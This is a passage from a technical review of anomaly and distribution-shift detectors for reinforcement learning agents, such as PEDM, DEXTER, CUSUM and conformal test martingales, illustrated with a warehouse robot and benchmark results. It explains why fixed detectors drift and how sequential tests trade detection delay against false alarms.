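Müller and colleagues also assume that enough normal data exist, since healthy runs are usually easy to record. Garov and Chaudhuri's results imply that a detector may need an amount of data that nobody can specify in advance unless the range of normal conditions has a known limit. Extra data can even make detection worse if engineers use them carelessly. Haider and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the highest score from healthy runs. This worked well in CartPole, with an F1 score of 0.92 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and missed anomalies). In HalfCheetah, a running task, F1 was only 0.60, compared with 0.83 when they used the average score instead. They attribute the weaker result to HalfCheetah's longer runs, which supplied more healthy data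 and therefore more unusually high scores. A percentile threshold would be less sensitive to these outliers.

The last assumption, that the agent receives no reward after deployment, doesn't hold for every system. Müller and colleagues exclude systems that do receive reward, on the grounds that statistical tests such as Greenberg and Mannor's already work well when the only concern is worse performance.

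### Novelty, danger, shift and poor performance

Researchers often use "anomaly" interchangeably with several other terms, but each of them can apply to different cases. For example, an anomaly needn't be new. A wheel jam is still outside the normal set the twenty-first time it happens, while a new wing of the building is unfamiliar to the robot but normal once the operator has approved it.

*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) uses "novelty" only for sudden, permanent changes and "anomaly" only for isolated events. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, likewise defines a novelty as sudden, previously unseen and impossible to anticipate. Gradual wear in a bearing is neither sudden nor an isolated event, so neither term covers it.

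An anomaly does not have to be dangerous. In one of Balloch's test worlds, stepping on lava loses the agent a point and ends the run, but later the lava becomes safe to walk on and opens a shortcut to the goal. Some learning agents never discovered this change, even though it removed a danger. Normal events can also be dangerous, such as forklifts crossing an aisle. Müller and colleagues call it a common misconception that all anomalies are dangerous, but point out that an anomaly must be detected before anyone can judge its danger.

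Distribution shift is a change in the overall mix of data. If December orders send the robot to a narrow aisle all day, the mix shifts even though each trip is normal. A child wandering into the warehouse once is an anomaly, but that minute barely changes the year's data.

Performance is also a poor substitute. The severe disturbances in CartPole reduced the policy's reward by only 2%. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) found that adding noise to the arm's true state in Acrobot, a task with a swinging two-part arm, tended to raise the reward. Conversely, an ordinary busy week can make deliveries late without any anomaly.

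Haider and colleagues expect a detector to report severe disturbances, which should affect the policy, but they don't require it to report minor ones. They acknowledge that the line between minor and severe isn't always clear. With changes of 1%, the policies lost at most 1% of their reward and the detector PEDM performed close to chance, which they consider tolerable. That is reasonable for a disturbance that stays at 1%. But a fault that grows by 1% a month compounds to 82% after five years, even though each month's change is minor compared with the month before.

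### Sensory and semantic anomalies

Haider and colleagues also distinguish anomalies by what they alter, adapting a scheme from image classification. There, a sensory anomaly changes how a picture looks, for instance through camera noise, and a semantic one introduces a new kind of object. A reinforcement learning agent has no list of object labels, so they redefined semantic anomalies as changes to the environment's dynamics. Nasvytis and colleagues made both terms precise:

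- A *sensory anomaly* changes what the agent observes but leaves the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) alone.
- A *semantic anomaly* changes those transition probabilities.

A smeared lens is a sensory anomaly, while a worn bearing is a semantic one. A fault that halves every motor command, as in Haider and colleagues' tests, is also semantic because it changes what the agent's chosen action does. Some events are both, such as Nasvytis and colleagues' example of a self-driving car in a hailstorm, where ice obscures the cameras and makes the road slippery.

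They also noticed that earlier tests mostly used noise that was independent from one step to the next, whereas a smudge on a lens causes the same error in image after image. They trained agents with independent noise and, partway through a run, made each error depend on earlier ones without making the noise any stronger. They did this to the observations in sensory tests and to the underlying states in semantic tests. PEDM's AUROC averaged 0.59 on the sensory tests and 0.57 on the semantic tests. These averages overstate its performance, because the scoring counted an AUROC of 0.4 as 0.6. Their own detector, DEXTER, uses ten steps at a time and had the best AUROC in 28 of the 30 settings. PEDM remained better at detecting severe, abrupt changes, for which one step is often enough.

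*DEEDEE* uses the same two categories and reports that many types of anomaly affect an agent's trajectory in related ways. That makes it easier for one simple detector to catch both categories.

### The generalisation-detection dilemma

An agent that copes well with a change may be poorly suited to detecting it. Müller and colleagues call this the *generalisation-detection dilemma*. Their argument is roughly that engineers make a policy work in new places by training it to ignore whatever doesn't affect the task. They may vary the scenery in the simulator, or train the network to treat two states alike if both lead to similar rewards and next states. The network's features then carry less information about the scenery, and a monitor that reads those features can't detect changes in it. What counts as irrelevant depends on the training objective, so if the objective omits something important,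 the features may omit it too.

For example, a self-driving car whose only goal is to get from one point on a highway to another may ignore signs of a forest fire starting in the surrounding landscape. A separate anomaly detector could report these signs to the operator.

The argument depends on the claim that a network loses information it doesn't need. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) illustrates this with two input variables, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Apart from a little noise, the correct label depends only on whether x₁ is positive. The best classifier therefore ignores x₂, and if its features keep only x₁, the input (1, 1000) looks ordinary.

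*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result for classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as X-rays. The features that identify an image as an X-ray don't help to distinguish one disease from another, so if training compresses the image as far as the task allows, the resulting representation contains no information about those features. Real networks compress less completely, but the effect is still large. Detectors based on medical-image classifiers had an error rate of 53% when the anomalies were handwritten digits, on a measure where a perfect detector scores 0% and guessing scores 95%. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes the same effect and predicts that it is severe only when all the training classes share one visual setting. A robot trained in a single building seems likely to be affected.

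Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied a reinforcement learning agent that could ask an expert for help when its situation seemed unusual. The agent played CoinRun, a game that rewards it for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training, and the agent learned to run right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and carried on to the wall. If its requests for help depended on its uncertainty about its next action, it mostly asked at the wall, after missing the coin. A detector fitted to the agent's internal features did better, but its requests had no apparent connection with the coin, and asking at random worked about as well.

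Trinh and colleagues trained two monitors directly on the test levels to find out whether the agent's features represented the coin. The monitor given the raw image triggered help requests on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The monitor given the agent's features triggered them on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to trigger requests near ledges, where coins often were, which suggests that the agent's features didn't represent the coin.

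The training objective in CoinRun was correct, since only the coin gave a reward. But running right earned the same reward throughout training, so an agent could succeed without representing the coin. Even a detector fitted to raw images barely beat the uncertainty scores without training on the test levels, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels.

A monitor can also benefit from learning to ignore irrelevant features. *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking* (2023) reports better detection of changed content when the detector favours features that stay stable across several training environments. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) shows that a classifier that relies on the background can confidently assign an unfamiliar object to a known class. A warehouse monitor that ignores the colour of the floor should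 therefore be better at spotting a fallen box. However, someone has to know what is content and what is background, and this can change, as when a forest fire in the background reaches the road.

Müller and colleagues suspect that one system can both generalise and report anomalies, and the CartPole result supports them. The policy performed almost as well under severe disturbances, while a separate model, PEDM, detected them with an AUROC of 0.96. Yang and colleagues also added a separate component to catch what their classifiers missed. A network trained on varied images rejected anything from the wrong domain, and a detector based on the classifier checked the rest. The second detector was needed because the general network's error rate was 0.9% for images from other domains but 79.7% for unfamiliar classes within the right one.

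The dilemma is therefore a strong reason not to build a monitor solely on the agent's own features, but it doesn't rule out a system that does both. CartPole is an easy case, though, because its state consists of five numbers that all describe the cart and pole, with no irrelevant background for the policy to ignore. PEDM can only predict the variables it receives, so if a car's state contained only its position and speed, PEDM would not detect that the forest beside it was burning.

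### Operational design domains

A separate monitor with a wider view still has to ignore most of what it receives, or it will raise alarms about harmless changes such as a new billboard. Müller and colleagues suggest using human knowledge to specify which variations are irrelevant. Engineers already do something like this when they write an *operational design domain*, a specification of the conditions under which a system must operate safely. For a self-driving car, it might require safe driving in any weather or traffic.

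An operational design domain for the warehouse robot might require a floor friction coefficient of at least 0.42 and a brake that responds within 0.02 seconds. These limits set a boundary between normal and anomalous conditions that a detector can't reliably learn from normal data. They also let the operator declare a condition normal before the robot encounters it.

Separate limits on floor friction and brake delay can permit an unsafe combination. At 2 metres per second, with a brake that responds instantly, the robot stops in 49 centimetres on the slipperiest permitted floor. With the slowest permitted brake, it stops in 45 centimetres on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5. Both distances are within the 50 centimetres available. With the slowest permitted brake on the slipperiest permitted floor, it needs 53 centimetres and overshoots the station. The robot also has no friction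 sensor, so the monitor must infer whether the floor meets the limit, however well the limit is written.

Conditions that the document doesn't list are harder to classify. If the monitor treats them all as abnormal, it raises an alarm at a billboard, but if it treats them as normal, it misses a fire. Müller and colleagues hope for less invasive methods in future. Until then, people also have to keep the document up to date.

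## Why a fixed detector loses track

The monitor can be out of date even if the operator's list of permitted conditions is current, because the detector's model and threshold separately define what counts as normal. Engineers fit both to reference data before the robot starts work, and a *fixed detector* never updates them. How it fails as the warehouse changes depends on whether it compares a single moment, a stretch of behaviour or the result of an action with the reference data.

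### Scoring a single moment

The simplest detectors measure how far the robot's present readings lie from the usual ones. The Mahalanobis distance, a statistical measure from 1936, does this while allowing for the way readings vary together. In the form that Mittag and colleagues use, the score for a list of readings x is

z = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the average of the reference data and Σ is their covariance matrix. The small term λI keeps the inverse stable when data are scarce or two readings nearly duplicate each other.

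Suppose the readings are speed and motor current, which normally rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.8. If both are one standard deviation above average, the score is 1.1. If speed is one standard deviation above average and current is one below, the score is 10, because that combination is rare even though each reading is ordinary by itself.

The formula works best when healthy readings form a single oval cloud. A robot that is either parked or travelling at 1.5 metres per second produces two clouds, and the average falls between them, at a speed the robot rarely has. *Kernel density estimation* handles this better because it scores a reading by how many reference readings lie nearby, but it works poorly with many variables. An *autoencoder* is a neural network that learns to compress healthy readings and reconstruct them. Its score is the reconstruction error, which can also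 be low for faulty readings if the network is flexible enough.

If these detectors receive only states, their input doesn't show which action led to which result. A resurfaced floor may leave every speed and position within its usual range and change only how the robot moves from one state to the next.

### Scoring a stretch of behaviour

Suppose a loose wheel makes the robot's speed alternate between 1.4 and 1.6 metres per second. Every reading is ordinary and the average is still 1.5, but the speed now changes by 0.2 at each step instead of 0.02. Detectors based on *time-series features* catch such faults by summarising a window of recent readings with quantities such as the average, spread, slope and typical change between steps, then scoring how unusual that summary is.

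DEXTER, the detector from Nasvytis and colleagues, calculates 794 features for each state variable over ten steps. It scores them with an *isolation forest*, which repeatedly splits the reference data at random values. An unusual point tends to end up alone after a few splits, so a short path gives a high score. DEXTER averages the scores across the variables. In one test where the observation was only time-correlated noise, DEXTER's AUROC was 0.89 and PEDM's was 0.51.

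*DEEDEE* reduces the 794 features to two. One is the window's average, and the other is the similarity between the latest value and the other nine,

k = c · exp(−d / σ²)

where d is the sum of the squared differences between them, and c and σ are settings that control the sensitivity. This detector matched or beat DEXTER in 17 of 24 tests with noise that was correlated over time. It trained in about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER. However, an average is also easy for harmless changes to disturb. If the operator raises the robot's usual speed from 1.5 to 1.7 metres per second, the first feature changes within ten steps and stays changed.

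### Scoring the result of an action

The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) compares an action's actual result with the predicted one. Haider and colleagues first run the policy under normal conditions and record every state, action and next state. They use part of the recording to train five neural networks and the rest to set the detection threshold.

Each network takes a state and an action and predicts the next state as a bell curve, with a mean μ and a variance σ² for each state variable. For one variable, training minimises

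½ log σ² + (s′ − μ)² / 2σ²

where s′ is the value that actually followed. The second term penalises errors, especially when the network has predicted a small variance. The first term stops the network from avoiding that penalty by always predicting a large variance. The five networks start from different random weights, and each trains on its own random resample of the data. They therefore tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce.

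Once the robot is at work, each network draws 200 possible next states from its prediction, making 1,000 in total. The detector calculates the squared error of each one against the actual next state and combines these errors into a single score, for which Mittag and colleagues use the smallest error.

Suppose all five networks predict that a command will move the robot 100 millimetres, with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. A healthy movement of 100.5 millimetres will be very close to one of the guesses, so it scores close to zero. A worn wheel moves the robot only 94 millimetres. The lowest of 1,000 guesses will typically be about 96.8, so the score is about 8. On a rough floor, where the standard deviation is 3 millimetres, the guesses range from about 90 to 110. One of them will be very close to 94, so the same worn wheel scores almost zero.

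A related detector, *ensemble disagreement*, measures only how much the networks' predictions differ and never compares them with the actual next state. It can flag an unfamiliar aisle, but not a resurfaced floor in a familiar one, because the networks still receive the same states and actions and so make the same predictions.

### A threshold that stays where it was

All these detectors end with a comparison between a score and a threshold. Suppose a healthy robot's score follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the threshold is 3 and the monitor makes one check a minute, or 1,440 a day. If harmless changes in the warehouse move the mean to m, the expected number of false alarms per day is

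1,440 × P(Z > 3 − m)

where Z is a standard normal variable. A fault that adds 4 to the score triggers an alarm with probability P(Z > −1 − m) at each check.

| Mean of the healthy score | False alarms per day | Chance of catching the fault at each check |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 84% |
| 1 | 33 | 98% |
| 2 | 230 | 99.9% |

If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, staff spend ten minutes a day on alarms at first, nearly three hours after the mean drifts to 1, and 19 hours after it drifts to 2. In principle the detector has become more sensitive to faults, but staff are unlikely to keep investigating. Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms can train operators to ignore alerts.

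A downward drift is harder to notice because it reduces the number of alarms. For example, the operator might lower the speed limit, which makes the robot's movements easier to predict. At a mean of −1, the detector catches only half of one-off events of size 4, such as a single hard knock. Yet it appears to have improved, because it raises only one false alarm every three weeks.

A lasting fault is checked repeatedly, so a large one is still caught quickly, but a smaller one can go undetected for hours. If the checks are independent, a fault of size 2 takes an average of 6 minutes to trigger an alarm when the mean is 0 and 44 minutes when the mean is −1. For a fault of size 1, the same drop in the mean raises the average delay from 44 minutes to 12 hours.

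False alarms can increase even if the mean stays the same. If the standard deviation of the healthy score rises from 1 to 1.5, the detector again raises 33 false alarms a day.

Some detectors come with a mathematical guarantee on false alarms, but the guarantee assumes normal conditions stay the same. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) uses conformal prediction. In the simplest form of this method, engineers collect 999 healthy scores and set the threshold at the tenth highest. A new healthy score then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, because it is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000. This holds for any distribution of scores, but only if the new score comes from the same process as the other 999. After the mean score drifts upward, high ranks become more likely and the 1% limit no longer applies.

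### New policy, old reference data

The reference data can also go out of date when nothing in the warehouse has changed. How often a transition appears in them depends on three factors:

d(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

Here d(s) is how often the policy π brings the robot to state s. When engineers install a new policy, the second factor changes, and the first usually changes too, because different actions lead to different states, while P, the physics, stays the same.

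Suppose a robot took corners at about 1.5 metres per second under its old policy, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and takes them at 2.5 under the new one. A Mahalanobis detector that reads only speed gives the new cornering a score of 25, compared with an average of 1 before the update. The detector therefore reports an anomaly at every corner, even though the robot is doing what its engineers intended.

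PEDM should be less affected because it estimates P, which hasn't changed. But its networks learned P only from states the old policy visited. Suppose the wheels slip by 4v² millimetres at speed v, and the reference data cover speeds from 1 to 2 metres per second. A straight line through the two ends of that range stays within 1 millimetre of the true slip between them. At 3 metres per second, the line predicts 28 millimetres, but the true slip is 36. Neural networks don't extrapolate in exactly this way, but they can also be wrong outside their training data, so an error there may come from the model and not from the wheels.

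The 2025 conformal method defines an anomalous transition as one whose probability has changed, which rightly excludes harmless policy updates. But the method must estimate those probabilities from recorded data, so unfamiliar speeds remain a problem.

Haider and colleagues fit both the model and the threshold to data from the one policy they intend to monitor. If a robot gets new software twice a year, engineers could record new data after each release. But a robot that learns continually keeps changing its policy, so by the time engineers have collected a week of reference data, the robot no longer uses the policy that produced the first day's data.

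### Eight detectors and nine anomalies

Mittag and colleagues measured how well eight fixed detectors do when their reference data are still current. They ran the detectors on LunarLander in OOD-RL-Bench, which they released in July 2026. They fitted the detectors to 30 healthy flights and tested them on 20 faulty flights for each of nine anomalies. Each flight lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault began a third of the way through.

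Five of the nine anomalies were inserted into recordings of healthy flights: sensor noise, readings that dropped to zero, readings shuffled in time, a shift in all the readings, and a delay. The other four happened during the flight, so the policy had to react to them. These were an engine command that stuck, movements that changed size abruptly, movements that changed size only while the main engine fired, and movements that changed size gradually.

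PEDM had the highest average AUROC, at 0.874, followed by time-series features at 0.839, while the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.649. Most of the sensor faults were easy to detect. For noise, dropout, shuffling and the shift, the best AUROC was at least 0.997. PEDM was also the best detector for the four anomalies below, but it was much less useful in practice than its AUROC suggests.

| Anomaly | AUROC | Normal moments flagged when catching 95% of anomalous ones | Average steps to first alarm (maximum 334) |
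|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt change in movement | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Gradual drift | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Observation delay | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Change only while main engine fires | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The delayed observations were up to ten steps old, but each was a plausible position for the spacecraft, so detectors that score single moments had no anomaly to flag. The main-engine fault was hard to detect because the craft moved normally whenever the engine was off.

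The last column shows that PEDM hardly ever raised an alarm for these faults early enough to be useful, and never raised one for the main-engine fault. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score from healthy validation data. Faulty moments often scored higher than healthy ones but stayed below that threshold. Time-series features had a slightly lower AUROC for the abrupt change (0.899) but raised the first alarm after 27 steps on average.

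The faults were also large. The abrupt change behind the 0.927 result made every movement 2.2 times its normal size. When Mittag and colleagues made movements only 15% larger, PEDM's AUROC fell to 0.608. The warehouse robot's worn wheel, which shortens each movement by 6%, is an even smaller change. The AUROC figures all come from one policy in one simulated environment, and the researchers present them mainly as a demonstration of the test suite.

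### Scores that rise in healthy runs

Mittag and colleagues also tested detectors on healthy flights, labelling everything after the first third as anomalous. With no fault to detect, a sound test should give an AUROC of about 0.5. One detector, which estimates how quickly similar trajectories move apart, scored 0.812. Five others scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

Some parts of a healthy flight, such as touching the ground on landing, are harder to predict than others. Suppose healthy scores are all about 1 in the first third of a flight and about 2 afterwards, and a "fault" introduced at that change has no effect. If researchers compare scores before and after the fault, every later score is higher, so the AUROC is 1.

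*Matched-time evaluation* removes this effect by comparing each moment of a faulty flight with the same moment of a healthy twin started from the same random seed. In the example, both scores are 2 at each step, so the AUROC is correctly 0.5. On the real benchmark, PEDM's average AUROC fell from 0.935 to 0.874 with matching. All the AUROCs in the table above are matched-time.

The twin flights come to differ in more than the fault itself. A stuck engine changes the spacecraft's path, and the policy reacts, so by step 300 the two flights may be in quite different positions. The comparison then measures the fault together with all its consequences. That is reasonable for judging whether a monitor would detect trouble, but it doesn't show that the detector identified the engine as the cause.

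Matched-time evaluation corrects the researchers' measurements but not the monitor itself. A deployed robot has no healthy counterpart for comparison, so its operator has only the score and the threshold. If healthy scores rise during a work shift, they will set off false alarms, as in the threshold example. This can happen within a single run of a few hundred steps.

### Fifteen detectors in six environments

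In November 2026, Mittag and colleagues published a larger comparison of fifteen detectors in six environments, including three simulated walking or running bodies and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. They trained ten policies for each environment and froze them before fitting any detectors. They set each fault's strength by measuring how much it altered the trajectories, without looking at detector performance, so that they could not pick strengths that happened to suit one method.

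Their own detector, Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility (ACTI), came from an idea in physics about running processes backwards. One neural network predicts the next state from the current state and action. Another predicts the previous state from the next state and the same action. The difference between their log-likelihoods is

iₜ = log q_f(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − log q_r(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

where q_f is the forward prediction and q_r the backward one. If a movement is hard to predict in both directions, perhaps because the floor is rough, the difficulty should largely cancel. A fault might affect the two directions differently and so remain visible.

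The detector then measures how far this difference is from its usual value at that point in a run, in standard deviations:

zₜ = |iₜ − μ(t)| / σ(t)

The average μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) come from healthy runs. The final score is the average of the last 20 values of z.

ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM, and it scored each transition more than 100 times faster. But Mittag and colleagues detected no benefit from its backward network. A version with only the forward network, and the same calibration and averaging, had an AUROC 0.002 higher, well within the statistical uncertainty, and raised alarms about two steps sooner. The researchers recommend this simpler version and say that without it as a control, they would have credited the wrong mechanism.

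At a medium fault strength, most of the improvement came from averaging over 20 steps instead of using one, which raised the AUROC by 0.040. Adjusting for the point in the run added 0.009, and giving the networks the policy's chosen action added 0.010. In an early trial with one policy and no healthy twins, including the action had appeared to add 0.09.

When Mittag and colleagues repeated the test with false labels on healthy runs, eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to find anomalies that weren't there. These included PEDM and even ACTI, which adjusts for the point in the run. That adjustment would also be hard to use in the warehouse, because step 300 of a simulated flight resembles step 300 of other flights, but a robot that works all day has no equivalent step. Engineers could perhaps adjust for the stage of each delivery instead, as long as deliveries keep following the same stages.

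The 0.958 average covers only the four faults whose strength the researchers could control properly in all six environments: sensor noise, sensor dropout, a sudden shift in readings and a stuck actuator. They could do this for gradual drift in three environments, and the results for drift were worse. The best AUROC for drift was 0.729 in LunarLander and 0.847 in Breakout. The LunarLander figure is lower than the 0.869 in the earlier benchmark, probably in part because it averages over weaker versions of the fault.

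### What the benchmarks leave out

None of these tests includes a policy that is still learning. OOD-RL-Bench uses one frozen policy, and the November study uses 60 frozen policies. Nasvytis and colleagues train one policy per noise level and then stop training, and *DEEDEE* follows the same procedure. The reference data always come from the policy under test, so the benchmarks never measure how well a detector works after the policy is updated.

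These tests also don't include lasting benign changes that a detector should leave unreported, so a detector would lose no points for raising an alarm at every new floor, speed limit and delivery route.

The minor disturbances that Haider and colleagues did not expect a detector to report are the closest thing to a benign change. Nasvytis and colleagues reused the same kinds of disturbance but counted a high AUROC as a success. DEXTER averaged 0.74 on the minor disturbances and 0.65 on the severe ones, so it was better at detecting the changes that, by the original standard, it was not expected to report.

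DEXTER's ten scores on minor disturbances were also suspiciously alike, from 0.71 to 0.76, although the disturbances were quite different. Its anomaly scores may have risen during each episode whatever the fault, which would affect the results because these tests compared moments before and after the change. But Mittag and colleagues found no such effect for DEXTER in their own environments. Testing DEXTER on matching episodes without a fault would settle the question.

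Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can you trust your Agent?* that a safety monitor shouldn't intervene if the environment has changed only slightly and the policy can still perform its task. Their experiments, which also used frozen policies, showed that harmless and potentially unsafe changes are hard to tell apart in practice. They also found that standard evaluations can be misleading, depending on how the researchers define "unknown".

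A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence of how well a fixed detector will perform after a benign change. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.958 means that a fault raises the average score by about 2.4 standard deviations. Suppose a new floor raises both healthy and faulty scores by 1 standard deviation. A matched-time test on the new floor would still give 0.958, because the gap between them hasn't changed. But with the threshold fixed at 3 standard deviations above the original healthy average, false alarms would increase 17-fold.

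The single threshold applies to both floors, so it must also separate faults on the old floor from healthy movement on the new one. The AUROC for that comparison is 0.85, but it drops to 0.62 if the new floor raises scores by 2.

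## Detecting a change quickly with few false alarms

A detector that compares each score with a threshold doesn't use earlier scores. With a threshold of 3 and one check a minute, a fault that raised the robot's score by 1 standard deviation took 44 minutes on average to trigger an alarm, because few individual scores exceeded the threshold. Twenty slightly high scores in a row are much stronger evidence of a fault than any one of them, so a detector that adds up evidence across scores can raise the alarm sooner without causing more false alarms.

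### Adding up the evidence

The classic way to do this is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". Page introduced it in 1954, according to the history of the field in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026). It needs two distributions, p₀ for scores under normal conditions and p₁ for scores after the change. Each new score x counts as evidence

L = ln( p₁(x) / p₀(x) )

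which is positive if the score is more likely after the change and negative if it is more likely under normal conditions. The detector keeps a running sum that can't fall below zero,

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Lₜ), starting from W₀ = 0,

and raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose healthy scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fault would raise the mean to 1. The formula then simplifies to L = x − 0.5. If the next five scores are 0.2, −0.4, 1.5, 0.9 and 2.1, the sum after each score is 0, 0, 1.0, 1.4 and 3.0.

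The reset at zero keeps a long healthy period from hiding a later fault. A healthy score lowers the sum by 0.5 on average, so without the reset, a month of healthy scores, one per minute, would take the sum to about −21,600. A faulty score raises the sum by 0.5 on average, so it would take another month of faulty scores to bring the sum back to zero.

### The limit on speed

After the change, the sum rises at each step by an average of

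D = Σ p₁(x) ln( p₁(x) / p₀(x) )

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one. It measures how much evidence of the change a typical score provides. The sum therefore takes about h/D steps to reach the threshold.

The threshold also determines how often false alarms occur. Suppose a new gambler arrives at every step with one coin and bets that the change has just happened. Each later score x multiplies the gambler's holding by p₁(x)/p₀(x). This is the same kind of bet that Gauthier and colleagues' monitor makes against an agreed policy. If nothing has changed, the factor averages Σ p₀(x) × p₁(x)/p₀(x) = Σ p₁(x) = 1, so each gambler still holds one coin on average, and after t steps the t gamblers together hold an average of t coins.

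W is the logarithm of the largest holding, or zero if every gambler is losing. By the time W reaches h, one gambler holds eʰ coins. The expected total grows by only one coin a step, so this takes at least eʰ steps on average. To keep false alarms an average of B steps apart, engineers can set h = ln B, which gives

detection delay ≈ ln B / D.

For two bell curves of equal width whose means differ by d standard deviations, D = d²/2. If false alarms are 10,000 steps apart on average, ln B is 9.2, so a shift of one standard deviation takes about 18 steps to detect and a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 1,840. Making false alarms rarer affects the delay much less. Increasing the average gap between them from 10,000 steps to 100 million only doubles it.

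In the example with one check a minute, a threshold of 3 on single scores gives a false alarm about every 740 checks. At the same rate of false alarms, the formula gives a delay of 13 minutes for the fault of size 1, compared with 44 minutes for the threshold.

No detector can do much better than CUSUM when the scores are independent and their distributions are known. Under these assumptions, Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM's worst-case delay is the shortest possible as false alarms become very rare, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal, according to Liu and colleagues.

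Engineers rarely know p₁, though, and p₀ may drift. CUSUM is better than a threshold on single scores at detecting small, lasting changes, including harmless ones. If a harmless change raises the healthy mean to 0.5, L averages zero, so the sum is as likely to rise as to fall and passes 9.2 roughly every hundred steps. A threshold on single scores that originally gave one false alarm in 10,000 steps would then give one in about 1,600.

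### Betting that something has changed

CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. *Conformal test martingales* better suit an operator who wants to limit the chance of *ever* getting a false alarm and doesn't know what a fault will look like.

They first give each new score a *conformal p-value*, which is the share of all scores so far, including the reference data, that lie below it. (Some versions count the scores above it instead.) This ranking relies on the scores being *exchangeable*, as Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *WATCH*, which extends the method to some kinds of expected change. Scores are exchangeable when every ordering of them is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one distribution. The p-values are then independent of one another and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

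A gambler with one coin now bets on the p-values. Before each score, the gambler chooses a number η between −2 and 2, and the score then multiplies the gambler's holding by

1 + η (p − 0.5).

If nothing has changed, p averages 0.5 and the bet is fair. If a fault raises the scores, p tends to exceed 0.5 and a gambler with a positive η gains. With η = 1 and every p-value at 0.8, the gambler's holding grows by 30% with each score and passes 20 coins after 12 scores.

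The holding in a series of fair bets is a *martingale*. By *Ville's inequality* of 1939, if nothing has changed, the chance that the holding ever reaches 1/α coins is at most α. To see why for α = 0.05, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 coins. Fair bets can't raise the average holding above one coin, so the gambler can reach 20 at most one time in 20. An operator who waits for 20 coins before acting therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever acting on a false alarm, however long the robot works.

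In *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), Vovk and colleagues proposed running such a test alongside a deployed predictor to find out when it needs retraining.

### Test-time contamination

The standard version of the test adds every new score to the pool it uses to rank later scores. After a fault, the pool fills with faulty scores, so later faulty scores start to look typical. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, call this *test-time contamination*.

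Suppose the pool holds 1,000 healthy scores and a fault makes every new score higher than all of them. The first faulty score gets a p-value of about 1. After m faulty scores, the next one lies above all the healthy scores and about half of the faulty ones, so its p-value averages

(1,000 + m/2) / (1,000 + m).

That is 0.75 after 1,000 faulty scores and 0.55 after 9,000. The robot is still just as broken, but its scores now look almost ordinary.

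The effect is worst when the change comes early, before the pool contains much healthy data. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas ran the standard test 50 times on a classifier facing a harmful shift. When the shift was present from the start, the gambler's holding didn't grow. When the shift came slightly later, the test detected it in only a small fraction of the runs, although it cut the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. They also point out that these tests don't in general distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones.

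Ranking every new score against only the original reference data would prevent contamination, but a finite sample never matches the true distribution exactly. If the reference scores are slightly low, healthy scores might get an average p-value of 0.53 instead of 0.5. A gambler who notices this can win steadily even though nothing has changed, so the test will eventually raise a false alarm. Shaer and colleagues confirmed in simulation that this version raises too many false alarms, especially with a small reference set.

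Their remedy is to charge the gambler for the uncertainty. Apart from a scaling constant, each score now multiplies the holding by

1 + η (p − 0.5) − |η| ε, where ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

and n is the number of reference scores. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of healthy scores below any given value is within ε of the share in the reference data. The gambler can expect to gain only if the p-values average more than ε away from 0.5.

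With δ = 0.1, the penalty ε is 0.12 for 100 reference scores and 0.039 for 1,000. For bell-shaped scores, these penalties correspond to shifts of about 0.44 and 0.14 standard deviations. No constant bet can be expected to win on a smaller shift, however long the fault lasts. Shaer and colleagues found that their test beat the standard one when the reference set had about 500 scores or more.

With δ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the overall limit on false alarms is 14.5% rather than 5%, because there is up to a 10% chance that the reference data are unusually misleading and the 5% limit doesn't apply. When Liu and colleagues ran the test on 1,100 simulated streams of 4,500 healthy scores, it raised only three false alarms.

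Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, do without the penalty by working out exactly how repeated comparisons with the same data depend on one another. The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. If nothing has changed, the chance that new score number t falls in a given gap is

(1 + number of earlier new scores in that gap) / (n + t).

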